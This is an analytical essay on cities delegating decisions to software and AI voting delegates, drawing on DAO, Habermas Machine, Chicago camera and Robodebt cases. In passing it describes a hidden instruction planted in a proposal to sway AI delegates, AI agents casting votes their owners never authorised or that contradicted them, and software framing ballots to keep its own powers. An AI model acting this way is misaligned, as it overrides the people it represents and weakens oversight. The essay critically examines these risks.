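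The city also has to make sure that 750 objections come from 750 different voters. British Columbia requires each resident's full name and address and allows one form per person. Lido has less need to check, because a holder gains no votes by splitting tokens among several accounts. *Blockchain Governance* (2024) found that Lido's voters were the least identifiable of those on the four platforms it examined.

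Signatures can be forged even when they carry names. In January 2026, Swiss police and prosecutors searched companies that collect signatures for constitutional initiatives, and authorities have found falsified signatures in several cases. The Swiss parliament has since signalled that it will allow trials of electronic collection. This could make forgery harder if each signature requires a secure digital identity, or easier if it doesn't.

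The example city could check all objections against the electoral roll and phone 50 of the 750 signers, chosen at random. If one objection in ten were forged, the city would have a better than 99 percent chance of reaching at least one person who had never signed. Officials should keep the names confidential, since a tenant might not object to her landlord's project if he could find out that she had.

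### Panels, automatic votes and expiry dates

A city can pay a small group of voters to review the software's changes, rather than rely on enough voters noticing them. It might invite 100 randomly chosen voters to meet for four days a year, show them changes the software has made or proposed, and let a majority send any of these to a public vote. If 60 percent of the city's voters would oppose a change once they understood it, a random panel of 100 has about a 97 percent chance of containing a majority against it. With 25 members, the chance is about 85 percent. Paying 100 people 100 euros a day for four days would cost 40,000 euros a year.

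People who accept an invitation to join the panel may have more free time or stronger opinions than those who decline. Officials can also influence the panel through the changes they select and how they explain them, so members should be able to choose some of the changes they review from the full list. The panel's recommendation may still fail in a vote. After nearly a year of hearings in 2004, a citizens' assembly of 160 people in British Columbia recommended a new voting system, according to Participedia. The Legislative Assembly of British Columbia records that 57.7 percent of voters supported the proposal in 2005, short of the required 60 percent. That assembly spent months on one large question, so it is weak evidence of how well a panel would check many small ones.

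An automatic vote doesn't require anybody to notice a problem. A cut to the bus line above the 10 percent limit would already send the timetable to the council, and a larger cut could send it to the voters. Switzerland automatically holds a popular vote on some major measures. Swissinfo counts 240 such votes between 1848 and 2021, of which 174 ended in approval.

Automatic votes work only for things the city can count, and the people they inconvenience will want to loosen the limits. In a full vote in 2026, Lido's token-holders raised the limit on Easy Track transfers to one affiliated foundation from $250,000 every three months to $5 million every six, ten times as much per year. The proposal did not increase the foundation's approved budget, but larger transfers can now pass without anyone voting for them. A city could have a higher limit expire after two years unless the council renewed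 it.

The council could set the same kind of expiry date for each power it delegates to software. If permission to adjust bus timetables lasts four years, the software loses it after that unless the council renews it, and people make the decisions again. With 40 such permissions, the council would consider about ten a year, few enough to examine the errors and objections under each. Expiry dates can also help when voters delegate to each other. Lido lets a token-holder take back voting power from a delegate at any time, but its overview mentions no expiry date, so a delegate may keep the votes of someone who has forgotten about the delegation.

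A council might renew all ten permissions in a single vote without reading them. Holding a separate vote on each would make this less likely. The council might also miss a renewal deadline during its summer break. To avoid leaving thousands of drivers without parking permits, the software could continue to issue them under the last approved rules for 60 days, but not change those rules.

If a city could afford only some of these remedies, it should probably start with automatic votes and expiry dates, which cost little and don't depend on anyone's attention. A panel is more useful for changes that stay within the limits but might be unpopular. Objections are the fastest remedy for harm that nobody thought to measure. If the software moves a bus stop 300 metres away from a clinic, it exceeds no limit, and the panel may not meet for two months. Patients will notice the next morning, and a sign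 at the old stop could tell them how to object.

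## Software that prepares the question or votes for citizens

If enough voters object to a bus cut to force a public vote, somebody has to find out what residents want, write the question and explain it to people with little time to read. Software can do much of this work. An AI delegate, software authorised to vote on a person's behalf, could even fill in the ballot.

Suppose 3,000 residents of the example city send in comments on the bus line. Software might summarise the comments, draft the text on the ballot, or vote on behalf of residents who have given it permission. Mistakes get harder to correct in that order. If the city publishes the comments, anyone can compare them with the summary. Voters can reject a badly drafted proposal, but they can't choose a better one that isn't on the ballot. After a secret ballot, nobody can find and take back a vote that the software cast wrongly.

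### The Habermas Machine

Consulting the public properly can take decades. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) describe how patients, doctors and other Americans helped rewrite the formula for allocating donated kidneys. The result was widely praised, but the process took 20 years. Several of these researchers had earlier built the Habermas Machine at Google DeepMind to help groups find common ground in minutes. They named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that people reach mutual understanding by exchanging reasons.

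Each member of a small group first writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A language model then drafts perhaps 32 statements that might express what the members have in common. A second model predicts from each member's opinion how that member would rank the drafts. The program counts these predicted rankings as if they were ballots and shows the group the top drafts. The members rank these themselves and write criticisms of the winner. The program uses the criticisms to produce new statements in the same way, and the members rank those too, then choose between the original winner and the revised one. One question takes about 15 minutes.

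The program can count the rankings by the Schulze method, which compares the statements in pairs. Suppose five residents consider three statements about the bus line: keep every departure (A), cut only late-evening departures (B), or cut evenly through the day (C). Two residents rank them A, B, C, two rank them C, B, A, and one ranks them B, A, C. B has the fewest first places, but three of the five prefer it to A and three prefer it to C, so B wins. If no statement beats all the others, the method uses a further rule to choose a winner.

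In the original experiment, published in 2024, participants endorsed the machine's statements more strongly than those of human mediators. The machine produced its statements in seconds, while the mediators needed several minutes. Revised statements won more approval than first versions, and groups were less divided afterwards. Results were similar in a demographically representative sample of people in the UK. Removing parts of the system showed that the simulated election contributed most to its success.

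This is good evidence that software can write a statement that a small group likes, though the system's own developers ran the experiment. In the first round the machine weighted majority and minority opinions in proportion to their numbers, but after the criticisms it gave minorities more than their share. The extra weight might be desirable if the majority had ignored a serious harm, but nobody had voted for it.

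Tessler and colleagues argue that designers have to build fairness into the drafting, the predictions and the count. The count is the easiest part to inspect because a city can choose the counting rule openly, and could choose one that gives minorities extra weight. The council should choose the rule because it affects every later summary.

Size is another difficulty. Revel and Pénigaud point out that the groups had about five members, and that tailoring a prediction model to each participant becomes impractical as numbers grow. Combining the city's 3,000 comments in groups of five would produce 600 statements, and repeating the process until one statement remained would take about five rounds in all. If an unusual but important point had an 80 percent chance of surviving each round, it would reach the final text only about a third of the time (0.8⁵).

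### Agents that deliberate alone

People who use the Habermas Machine still have to write opinions and criticisms. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where AI agents do this for their users. An agent interviews its user and keeps notes on her views. At intervals she chooses, it looks through the open discussions and joins those it judges it knows enough about. It writes an opinion in her name, ranks the proposed group statements and may add one of its own. The site picks the winning statement by the Schulze method. The user can correct anything her agent has written.

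By the time of the study, the site had hosted 140 deliberations with 159 agents. Opinions that agents wrote from their notes resembled one another more than opinions based on an interview about the topic, with average similarity scores of 0.745 and 0.649 (identical texts score 1). In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase. Opinions from agents that users ran elsewhere, presumably on a wider range of models, were just as alike, and longer notes didn't make opinions more distinctive. Only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, so the size of the difference is uncertain, but the agents may well have filled gaps in their notes with the models' usual answers.

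Only 8 of the 91 people whose agents had submitted an opinion through the site had ever revised one. Some of the others may have been satisfied, but the site emailed users only once a week about a single action, so many probably never looked at what their agents had submitted. Correcting an agent's notes also doesn't change its earlier opinions.

The site's experience also matters for drafting ballots. Low and colleagues compared ten ways of producing a group statement, using two language models as judges. Statements that agents recognised as their own tended to be vague. A model told to be specific wrote more practical proposals, but they represented the agents less well. A ballot on bus cuts has to state how many departures the city will cut and when, even though a vaguer statement such as "Buses should serve everyone fairly" might please all 3,000 residents.

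### What agreement with the majority proves

*DAO-AI* (Capponi, Gliozzo and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an AI agent could vote like the members of blockchain organisations such as Lido. The agent read the text, online discussion, voting record and market data for each of 3,383 past proposals from eight organisations, then chose the option it predicted would most help the organisation's long-term growth.

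The researchers measured agreement by the share of voting power that backed the agent's choice and by the share of individual voters who backed it. Voting power depends on how many tokens people hold. If 20 large holders with 80 percent of the tokens vote yes and 80 small holders with the rest vote no, an agent that votes yes scores 80 percent on the first measure and 20 percent on the second. DAO-AI averaged 91 percent on both.

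It also matched the final result in 92.5 percent of cases, compared with 76.6 percent for the average regular voter. This sounds impressive, but most such proposals pass. If 90 percent pass, a program that always votes yes matches the result 90 percent of the time without reading anything. If *a* is an agent's agreement with the results and *b* is that of the always-yes program, the share of the program's misses that the agent eliminates, on balance, is:

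*g* = (*a* − *b*) / (1 − *b*)

DAO-AI eliminates a quarter of the misses if *b* is 90 percent, and 70 percent of them if *b* is 75 percent. Capponi and colleagues do not report *b*. *Voting Biases in Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Governance* (Balietti, Saggese and Strohmaier, 2026) cites acceptance rates of about 75 to 90 percent on three early platforms. In the paper's own data on 127,281 proposals, approving options received about 80 percent of the voting power.

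Close votes are a harder test. On 156 proposals where the winning option had at most 60 percent of the voting power, DAO-AI matched the result 54.2 percent of the time. On the 118 of these with two main options, it matched 58.1 percent, which is within the range of 41 to 59 percent that coin flips would usually score on that many votes. Public votes are often more like these close votes. Swiss voters upheld only 58 percent of challenged acts, so a program that always voted yes would have been right only 58 percent of the time.

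DAO-AI could agree with the majority on every vote and still not be a good delegate, because a resident who opposes a popular road needs a delegate that votes against it, even if the road is approved anyway.

### Thirty students and a village

*Training AI to Govern for Us* (Hall, Fleming and Mayhew, 2026) describes a test in Andrew Hall's class at Stanford of whether agents could match individuals' votes. Thirty students voted on ten shareholder proposals without knowing that their answers would later serve as a test. Each student then explained her views to an agent. On average, the agents matched 62 percent of the students' votes, compared with 50 percent for coin flips. How often a student voted no also matters, since an agent that always voted no would have matched 70 percent of the votes of a student who rejected seven of the ten proposals.

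Two agents matched all ten votes. One student had asked her agent for the questions it predicted she would find hardest, and the other had told his agent to challenge his answers. Both methods seem promising, but two successes are too few to show that they work reliably.

The class then put the agents in a mock legislature where they could trade votes for tokens, and students could not intervene. One agent sold its vote on the issue its student cared least about and spent the tokens on other issues. Another voted against all its student's preferences without a clear explanation, and many agents spent tokens on votes they already had. The agents had some information about their students' opinions but little about which ones mattered most. Some students also discovered they had no settled opinion for an agent to learn.

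Cosmos Institute's *We Gave a Village Personal AI Agents. Here's What Happened*, the organisers' own account, describes a June 2026 trial in a month-long community in California, where residents created 82 AI personas to allocate a shared fund of real money. The personas assessed 35 proposals, and a program combined their estimates into ten decisions of 1,000 dollars each. The money went to projects including a sauna, a trauma-imaging study and a bucket hat. One owner said their persona had voted much as they would have, while another had to correct a vote. The owners did not confirm the final allocation before the system recorded it, though the organisers say more consequential decisions would require that confirmation.

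### Event Horizon's missing voters

Event Horizon, a company that built voting agents, ran a longer trial at Arbitrum, one of the organisations in the DAO-AI study. According to the blog post *Lessons Learned from the First Wave of Experiments with AI in Governance*, Arbitrum supported the company so that more people would vote. The target was 2,625 participants, but only about 10 to 15 voted on each proposal. The company then switched to AI agents, which cast 80 to 90 votes per proposal.

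Participation appeared to rise, but the extra voters were programs. Members formally objected that they had never authorised the change. The experiment ended around September 2025, when the company's one-year grant of voting power expired and Arbitrum did not renew it.

The same post mentions a proposal by Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, for personal agents that learn an individual's preferences and vote on her behalf. Such an agent would at least have an identifiable owner who could switch it off, but the trials so far give little reason to think she would notice when to do so.

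### A voice for people without time

The best argument for AI delegates is that the present system leaves many people out. A nurse who works nights and cares for her father may never read a notice about her bus line. A delegate could read all 720 notices the city issues each year and act on the few that affect her. She already lets councillors vote for her, but each councillor represents thousands of people and can't follow everyone's wishes. An imperfect delegate might serve her better than relying on a councillor or saying nothing.

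One objection is that predicting a citizen's vote differs from letting her cast it. She may change her mind once she hears the arguments, or discover that she has to choose between two things she wants. Revel and Pénigaud add that people can accept a voting result partly because everyone can understand how the count works. Nobody can check in the same way how a model turned a conversation into a ballot. A councillor also has to defend her votes in public, whereas a citizen may never learn what her software delegate did.

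Delegates that share a model may also share its errors. Suppose 60 percent of the city's voters oppose a plan, and everyone uses a delegate that matches their view 62 percent of the time. If the errors are independent, about 52.4 percent of the delegates vote against the plan (0.6 × 0.62 + 0.4 × 0.38). With 150,000 votes, that is enough to defeat the plan almost every time. But if a shared fault switches one in twenty of the opposing votes, opposition falls to 49.8 percent and the plan passes.

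Such a fault could be a political bias. Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues (2024) reported in *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* that some models leaned progressive and libertarian on multiple-choice tests, though they were more balanced in ordinary conversation. Those models are now old, but a delegate's task is closer to the test than to conversation, because the delegate has to pick an option.

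Someone could also cause the fault deliberately. A hidden instruction in a proposal might affect every delegate that reads it. Even without one, a developer who wants a building permit could privately test a hundred versions of his proposal on the same model and publish the one it rates highest, which he couldn't do with the city's voters.

The city should therefore let software inform people about elections and referendums but not vote on their behalf. The nurse's software could alert her that the city plans to cut her bus, and show her the best arguments on each side and how to vote or object. If she doesn't respond, it should not record a vote or an opinion for her. She would still miss some votes, but the city would not count a model's guess as her consent. A club could reasonably try software delegates for small grants, provided that members agree first and can reverse the result.

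### A ballot about the software's own powers

Suppose the software's permission to adjust bus timetables is about to expire, and the council asks voters whether to renew it. The software has the passenger data and can write a clear question in seconds: "Should the city continue to match bus services to demand?" An equally accurate question, "Should software keep the power to cut bus services without a vote?", could easily produce a different result.

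The software's draft can favour keeping its powers even if the software has no wish to keep them. Its supplier will lose revenue if voters say no, and the transport department will lose a convenient tool. Its data describe people who still take the bus and leave out those who stopped. A summary based on those data could make the cuts look harmless even if every sentence were accurate.

In a study of blockchain votes, Balietti and colleagues found that an option the proposal's author had voted for received a share of voting power 58.8 percentage points higher than an otherwise similar option. Being listed first was associated with a 7.7-point advantage. In proposals where the author voted, about a third of the author's advantage came from the author's own tokens. The rest doesn't prove that proposal authors influence voters, since they may propose what others already want. The advantage was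 also smaller in the largest organisations. Even so, it is large enough to justify keeping an interested party away from the wording.

The software that exercises a power should not summarise opinions, draft questions or cast votes on whether to extend, limit or end that power. It can supply figures for an independent auditor to check. Using a rival company's model to write the draft would be a weak safeguard, because models from different companies often make the same mistakes. The same problem would arise if residents' software delegates ran on the model whose powers were on the ballot.

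An election office could write the question instead, and supporters and opponents could each write a page of arguments. Officials may have interests too, so the office should test the wording, for example by putting each version to 400 randomly chosen voters. If support differed between versions by more than about seven percentage points, the difference would probably not be due to chance, and the office should rewrite the question. Only about ten permissions come up for renewal each year, so people have time to do this work themselves.

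## How control can pass from voters to the software and its operators

Voters might renew the software's power over bus timetables in a fair vote and still have little control over the buses, because the councillors who supervise the software for them know mainly what they read in its reports. *The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) describes the danger that officials keep their titles and their right to sign while the practical power to decide moves to whoever or whatever prepares their papers. In the opposite case, Albania gave a program the title of minister without clearly giving it any power.

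### Drafts for the emperor

Niu takes the pattern from Chinese imperial history. In 1380 the first Ming emperor abolished the post of prime minister to keep all executive power for himself, which left the emperor with more documents than one person could handle. The court created a Grand Secretariat, whose members read incoming reports and attached a slip with a proposed reply to each. Only the emperor could approve a reply, and he was free to write his own. But to reject a draft he had to work through the problem himself, while approving it took only a stroke of red ink. Niu quotes a later history of the dynasty, which records that the emperor approved whatever the secretaries proposed.

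The example city's transport committee could end up in the same position. Suppose it has to approve a timetable on which 3,000 residents have commented. A councillor who spent a minute on each comment would need 50 hours, so the committee reads the software's two-page summary of the ten most common subjects. Forty patients have written that they would lose the only early bus to their clinic, but this is the fourteenth most common subject, so no councillor hears of it. The software has also attached a finished timetable, and no one at the meeting knows how to draw up another if the committee rejects it.

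The committee loses control even though every sentence in the summary may be true, because the summary omits the clinic and takes a lot of work to check, and because approving the draft is much easier than replacing it. Whoever set the limit of ten subjects, perhaps an engineer at the supplier, had more influence over the clinic bus than the committee did.

### Fewer recorded failures in more digital states

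Niu suspects that capable digital administrations absorb their mistakes quietly, and looked for signs of this in ten rich democracies from 2016 to 2024. The failures come from the AI Incident Database, a public collection based largely on media reports. The measure of digital administration is the Online Service Index, part of a United Nations survey, which scores a country's online public services from 0 to 1. The main model is:

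*y* = *a* + *b* × *s* + *c* × *t*

Here *y* is 1 if the database contains any AI failure from a given country and year, and 0 otherwise. *s* is the country's score in the previous year, and *t* is the year. Each country has its own constant *a*, so the model compares each country with itself over time. Niu also controls for wealth, urbanisation and high-tech exports.

| Outcome | Effect of the online-services score (*b*) | Standard error | Observations |
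|---|---|---|---|
| Any recorded failure, linear model | −1.004 | 0.498 | 80 |
| Any recorded failure, logistic model | −6.337 | 3.190 | 48 |
| Recorded failures per million people (logarithm) | −0.018 | 0.124 | 80 |

In the linear model, a country whose score rises by 0.1 is about ten percentage points less likely to have a recorded failure that year. For the same rise, the logistic model predicts that the odds fall by almost half. The logistic model suits yes-or-no outcomes better, but it could use only the six countries that had failures in some years and none in others. The number of failures per million people shows no clear relation to the score. In a separate model, countries with a better-educated population went on to develop a larger AI workforce, so Niu concludes that the same states can build up AI and hear less about its failures.

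The evidence is weak. The linear result misses the usual 5 percent threshold for statistical significance, and the logistic result only just meets it and is based on very few countries. The United Nations publishes its index every two years, so about half of the yearly scores are presumably repeats or estimates.

The database also covers much more than government. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) found that incident databases link OpenAI to more incidents than any company listed with the American securities regulator except Alphabet, Google's parent. Better online services at a tax office are unlikely to reduce news reports about a company's chatbot. Almost all the media reports in the database are in English, according to *From Incidents to Insights* (2025). This may explain why, in Niu's appendix, coordinated market economies (a group that usually includes Germany) were about 30 percentage points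 less likely to have a recorded failure than liberal market economies, most of which are English-speaking. The main model removes such differences if they stay constant, but it cannot fully correct for changes in media attention. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) predicts that these changes will raise the number of reports when AI is in the news and lower it as AI becomes routine.

Even with better data, there would be a simpler explanation, which is that well-run digital states make fewer mistakes. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) lists what has to happen before a failure enters a database. Somebody must detect the harm, recognise AI as its cause, record it and report it, and the database must then pick up the report and judge it relevant. If a country has *F* failures a year and each has an independent chance *v* of getting through all these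 steps, the probability of at least one entry is:

1 − (1 − *v*)^*F*

With 20 failures and a 5 percent chance that each becomes public, the probability that at least one does is 64 percent. That probability falls to 40 percent if better administration prevents half of the failures, or if it prevents none but halves the chance that each becomes public. Niu's data contain only the entries, so they cannot show which of these happened, as Niu acknowledges. To tell them apart, researchers would need a count of failures that did not depend on complaints.

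Niu leans towards suspicion of systems that attract little public attention, because Robodebt and the Dutch childcare-benefits affair both followed long periods without much scrutiny in highly digital countries. But both failures eventually became public, so they cannot show how often a system that attracts little attention is causing harm. Robodebt did not escape attention for very long either. The National Anti-Corruption Commission records that the scheme had attracted public criticism by the end of 2016, and that the department paused it in January 2017. The criticism led to the pause, but an official misled the Ombudsman, who then found the scheme lawful, and this helped it to resume. It ran until after the government's own senior lawyer advised against it in September 2019.

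### A tenth of a second in Chicago

Control can also pass to operators when they change a setting that nobody outside the office knows about. Chicago issued about 5 million red-light camera tickets between 2003 and September 2014, which brought in more than $520 million. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Red-Light Camera Program Review* (2014) says the city had told its supplier, Redflex, to reject any case where the yellow light lasted less than three seconds. When Xerox took over the cameras in February 2014, the city told it to accept 2.9 seconds. Officials justified this with an engineering standard that allows signals to vary by a tenth of a second.

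The unannounced change produced 77,000 additional tickets at 100 dollars each, according to ABA Journal's *Chicago generated 77,000 additional red-light tickets by shortening yellow-light times, report says*. Despite that headline, the lights had not changed. The inspector general saw no problem with the new standard and said in an interview that the drivers were "all pretty much still breaking the law" (quoted in Streetsblog Chicago, 2014). That is a fair point about the drivers, but officials had decided, without a vote or an announcement, that the city would collect 7.7 million dollars more from them. Some judges who heard objections dismissed such tickets, and the city agreed to restore the three seconds.

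In another case, nobody could say who had changed a camera's speed setting. The camera was supposed to ignore cars moving at less than 15 miles an hour, but for about seven weeks in 2011 it recorded cars as slow as 5 miles an hour, which led to 1,618 extra tickets. A technician inspected it during that period and noted no problem with the setting. Redflex had kept some maintenance records only on the computers at the intersections, and Xerox erased those computers to reuse them. By 2014 the inspectors could not establish whether the change had been deliberate.

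### What only the supplier knows

Chicago depended on Redflex mainly for information, since it was able to replace the company as its supplier. The contract required Redflex to check the data daily for anomalies, but the city had no record of ever asking for the results. Staff said they had seen their job as keeping the cameras running and had left the cameras' accuracy to the company. The Chicago Office of Inspector General concluded that the department had "passively relied" on its supplier. Newspaper reporters found the jumps in ticket numbers before the department did.

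A government can depend on a supplier even for software it builds itself. Privacy International's *From Big Oil to Big Algorithm* notes that Consult, a British government tool that sorts responses to public consultations, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o model. If OpenAI withdrew or altered the model, officials would have to retest the tool or rebuild it on another model, at a time OpenAI chose.

### Skills and savings

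Officials may also lose the ability to take the work back. Suppose the example city's permit office replaces 15 percent of its staff each year, and the newcomers only confirm the software's decisions. After ten years, only about a fifth of the staff would ever have decided cases themselves (0.85¹⁰). But none of the failures described so far clearly shows officials who had forgotten how to do work they once did well. Chicago comes closest, but its staff seem never to have checked the cameras' accuracy.

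The effect on budgets is better documented. If the example city keeps three of its ten officials as reviewers, it saves 420,000 euros a year at 60,000 euros a post. Once the council has spent that money on a swimming pool, it can only return to human decisions by finding another 420,000 euros and recruiting seven people. Applicants also come to expect faster decisions, and a café owner used to an answer within minutes won't easily accept a three-week wait. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes a loop in which algorithms speed up decisions and people then need more algorithms to keep up.

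Savings targets helped create Robodebt. *How rebuilt institutions can prevent another Robodebt*, a brief from the Australian National University, argues that senior officials had gradually extended their checks on benefit recipients over 30 years to meet annual budgets. The department only delivered services and had no other way to find the savings that ministers demanded. The scheme began as a budget measure, and later budgets expanded it, according to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme. Stopping it would therefore have left a gap in the government's accounts.

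The prospect of losing revenue does not always prevent a reversal. In 2017 Chicago gave drivers a grace period of 0.3 seconds after the light turned red. DNAinfo (2017) reported that under this rule the city would have issued 29 percent fewer tickets in 2016 and lost about $17 million in fines.

Denmark shows what can happen when a government switches its software off. The tax authority, SKAT, launched the first part of a debt-collection system called EFI in September 2013 and planned to save 315 person-years of work with it. Rigsrevisionen, the national audit office, wrote in its *Report on SKAT's management of arrears* (2014) that the launch caused significant problems while unpaid debts were growing. Its *Report on SKAT's (the Danish customs and tax administration) system modernization project* (2015) covered the whole IT programme, which had cost about 1.5 billion kroner, almost three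 times the plan, and had saved 190 of an expected 905 person-years. SKAT also had no satisfactory plans for recovering from a breakdown of EFI.

A faulty system can be fairly easy to stop but very slow to replace. EFI has been out of use since September 2015, according to *Municipal arrears*, a page by the debt-collection company Collectia. A year later the tax minister demanded 692 million kroner from the supplier, KMD, although he accepted that SKAT was partly responsible. KMD called the demand unreasonable, according to The Copenhagen Post's *Danish tax authority demands huge compensation figure from IT firm* (2016). Rigsrevisionen (2019) found that the ministry was still developing a replacement and connecting creditors to it to restore debt collection. The present collection agency, Gældsstyrelsen, still warns people that the debts it shows them may be wrong because of EFI's errors.

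### Human departments do the same

Niu's historical intermediaries were all people. A transport department staffed by people also summarises comments, leaves some out and hands the committee a finished timetable. In Robodebt, officials rather than software kept the legal doubts from Cabinet and the Ombudsman. Defenders of automation can add that software leaves better records. Chicago's cameras stored the speed of each car, so the inspectors could count how many tickets the wrong setting had caused. Nobody could have made that count if a police officer had become stricter for seven weeks.

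*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) suggests that researchers may eventually be able to examine an AI system's reasoning more deeply than anyone can examine a person's, and that AI could show elected bodies who would gain or lose under each option. But it warns of "values laundering", in which a political choice looks like a neutral calculation.

The defenders are right that a city should compare its software with a real department, not an ideal one. But a real department employs many people, and one of them may take the clinic bus or mention the complaints to a councillor. If one program writes the summaries for every committee, it can leave the same thing out of all of them. Chicago's records preserved the tickets but not the changes to the settings behind them, which the city most needed to find out who was responsible.

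### Logs, objections and separate checks

Chicago's inspectors recommended that the city publish the cameras' settings and every change to them. The example city could block any change until a public log shows the old and new values, who ordered the change, the reason and the number of people it will probably affect. A forecast of 77,000 more tickets would have been hard to overlook. The log should also cover updates to the supplier's model and changes to settings that seem minor, such as the limit of ten subjects in a summary.

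Someone could change a setting without logging it, so the city should automatically compare the actual settings with the log every night. Alarms based on results can help, but they are better at catching sudden changes than slow ones. Chicago and Xerox developed an alarm that compares each day's violations with the average of the previous 60 days. If violations rose by 0.5 percent a day, they would always be about 16 percent above that average. An alarm set at 25 percent would never sound, even though violations would increase about sixfold in a year.

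*AI Governance under Political Turnover* (2026) argues that stable, published rules may also let a later government study the system from inside and find out what it can get away with. A new mayor could, for example, test invented applications until she knew which unfair refusals would pass every check. The city should therefore publish its settings but keep some of its checks unpredictable.

To preserve dissent, Niu proposes that important outputs come with a written critique and a recorded decision on it. The system should also list the documents it found but left out, with the reasons. The transport committee would then see that the software had omitted 40 comments about a clinic because the subject did not come up often enough. These steps are worth taking for council papers, but people would soon stop reading a critique attached to every parking permit. Objections also have to reach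 the person who decides. Robodebt's lawyers put their doubts in writing, but the proposal for Cabinet left those doubts out. A city could require officials to attach any written legal objection to the proposal, and let whoever wrote the objection send a copy directly to the auditor.

Niu would also separate the people who run a system from those who judge whether it is safe to release. As proof that the second group is independent, Niu would look for a record of releases it had delayed or blocked. Separation is not enough if the checkers see the wrong evidence. In Chicago, a second company, IBM, reviewed the pictures before the city issued a ticket. The pictures showed cars running a red light, so IBM could not have noticed the wrong speed setting from them.

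Australia's Ombudsman was independent of the department but depended on its officials for documents. According to the Royal Commission's findings, which the National Anti-Corruption Commission reproduces, officials gave him the early legal advice but falsely told him the scheme had since changed. They withheld the instructions behind that advice, which would have exposed the falsehood. A city's auditor should therefore be able to open the files, settings and logs without asking the department to select them.

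### Practising without the software

If the example city switched off its software, its three reviewers could decide at most about 60 of the 200 cases that arrive each working day. After four weeks, about 2,800 cases would be waiting. The city should decide in advance which cases can wait. It could keep paying existing housing benefits and treat expiring parking permits as valid, so that the reviewers could start with new claims from people who can't pay their rent.

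The reviewers also need practice. If officials decided 5 percent of all cases without seeing the software's answer, this would take about 830 hours a year and cost roughly 30,000 euros, or 7 percent of what the city saves. Twice a year, during a quiet period, the city could switch the software off for a few days and work from its own copy of the data, on computers the supplier doesn't control. This might reveal problems before a real failure, such as an incomplete copy or a password nobody has. It would not prepare the city for a shutdown of several years like Denmark's, because the city would then need money to hire more staff.

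The council should also decide who may stop the software and who may restart it. The head of permits should be able to stop it without waiting for a meeting. Restarting is less urgent, and Robodebt resumed on the basis of a report that relied partly on false information. The city could therefore require a council vote before any restart, after the auditor has examined the fault and told the council in person what she found.

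## How to test and audit such an arrangement

Before a council votes to start or restart its software, it needs evidence that the software works. The city can replay old cases, run the software alongside its officials without using the results, let it make a limited number of real decisions, and then check random samples of its decisions for as long as it runs. An outsider can also audit the whole arrangement. The first two tests are inexpensive and harm nobody, but they miss faults that appear only once decisions take effect.

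### Good enough compared with whom

Coglianese and Lai (2022) argue in *Assessing Automated Administration* that a government should compare software with the officials who do the work now, not with a perfect decision-maker. Officials are inconsistent too, and in American disability benefits, results have varied markedly from one official to the next. If the city's officials get 3 percent of housing-benefit reviews wrong and the software gets 2 percent wrong, rejecting the software because it makes mistakes would leave more tenants with wrong decisions.

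The city can make this comparison only if it measures its officials' errors in the same way. It should also ask why the officials perform as they do. Coglianese and Lai suggest that a chatbot could be a big improvement for people who now wait hours on the telephone, but hiring a few more people to answer calls could be one too. A council that has underfunded an office should also consider hiring.

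An average can also hide who bears the errors and how long they last. Suppose that 200 of the city's 2,000 housing-benefit reviews concern tenants with irregular incomes:

| | Officials | Software |
|---|---|---|
| Errors among 1,800 tenants with steady incomes | 36 (2 percent) | 18 (1 percent) |
| Errors among 200 tenants with irregular incomes | 4 (2 percent) | 22 (11 percent) |
| All errors | 40 (2 percent) | 40 (2 percent) |
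| Average time until the city corrects an error | 2 weeks | 12 weeks |
| Total time tenants spend with a wrong decision | 80 weeks | 480 weeks |

The software and the officials have the same average error rate, but tenants with irregular incomes are more than five times as likely to suffer an error under the software. All tenants also wait longer for a correction when the software decides, perhaps because an official who knows the file can fix an error after one phone call.

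Coglianese and Lai tell administrators to ask whether some users suffer disproportionately, so the equal totals would not satisfy them either. They add that a group can fare worse than others under an algorithm and still fare better than it did before. If officials had wrongly decided 15 percent of the irregular cases, an error rate of 11 percent would be an improvement for those tenants. The city should therefore compare each group's results with its own past results as well as with those of other groups. In the table, tenants with irregular incomes fare worse on both comparisons. But the city can use a different method for each group. If software reviews the steady incomes and officials keep the irregular ones, the total falls to 22 errors.

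### Replaying past cases

To replay past cases, the city gives the software 1,000 old files and compares its answers with what officials decided. Each file must be as it was on the day of the decision. The tenant with late wages sent in her payslips afterwards, and if they are in the file, the software will do better in the test than it would have done at the time. The city should also leave out any cases the supplier used to build or adjust the software.

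Suppose the software and the officials disagree on 60 of the 1,000 files. Experts decide these again without knowing who gave which answer, and find that the software was right in 40 and the officials in 20. On these files, the software made half as many errors as the officials. But both may have given the same wrong answer on some of the other 940 files. If the experts check 100 of those and find two errors, there are probably about 19 in all. The software then has about 39 errors and the officials about 59, so over all the files it made about two-thirds as many errors as they did.

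Replay is less reliable when the right answer depends on what happened later. Coglianese and Lai cite research estimating that algorithms could reduce pretrial jailing by up to 42 percent without raising crime. Researchers can see whether a released defendant committed another crime, but they must estimate what a jailed one would have done. The city would have the same problem with small grants. If officials funded 600 of 1,000 applicants and the software would have funded 100 of the others, the city would have no record of whether those 100 would have spent the money properly.

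Old files also reflect only past circumstances. Coglianese and Lai give the example of an economic forecasting model that works in stable years and fails in a pandemic. Replaying old files would not show the city how its software handles a type of employment contract that became common only this year.

### Running silently beside officials

In a silent parallel run, officials decide every case as before, and the software decides the same cases, but its decisions have no effect. Over three months this would cover about 12,500 of the city's cases. The city would learn whether the registers respond in time, whether the software can read a photo of a crumpled payslip, and how many errors officials make today. Ten officials cost 150,000 euros for three months, but the city would have to pay them anyway.

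The officials must not see the software's answers, or the city will be measuring how often they follow advice. When the answers differ, a third person should decide the case. The city should promptly correct any error by an official, so that it doesn't knowingly leave people with wrong decisions for the sake of a test.

A silent run cannot show how people will react, because nobody receives the software's letters and so nobody can misunderstand them or appeal. Café owners also have no chance yet to discover that an application stating exactly 1.5 metres always succeeds. A run from September to November would also miss the January fee rise and the rush for summer tables, so the city would have to run old cases from those periods through the software.

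### A limited release with a stopping rule

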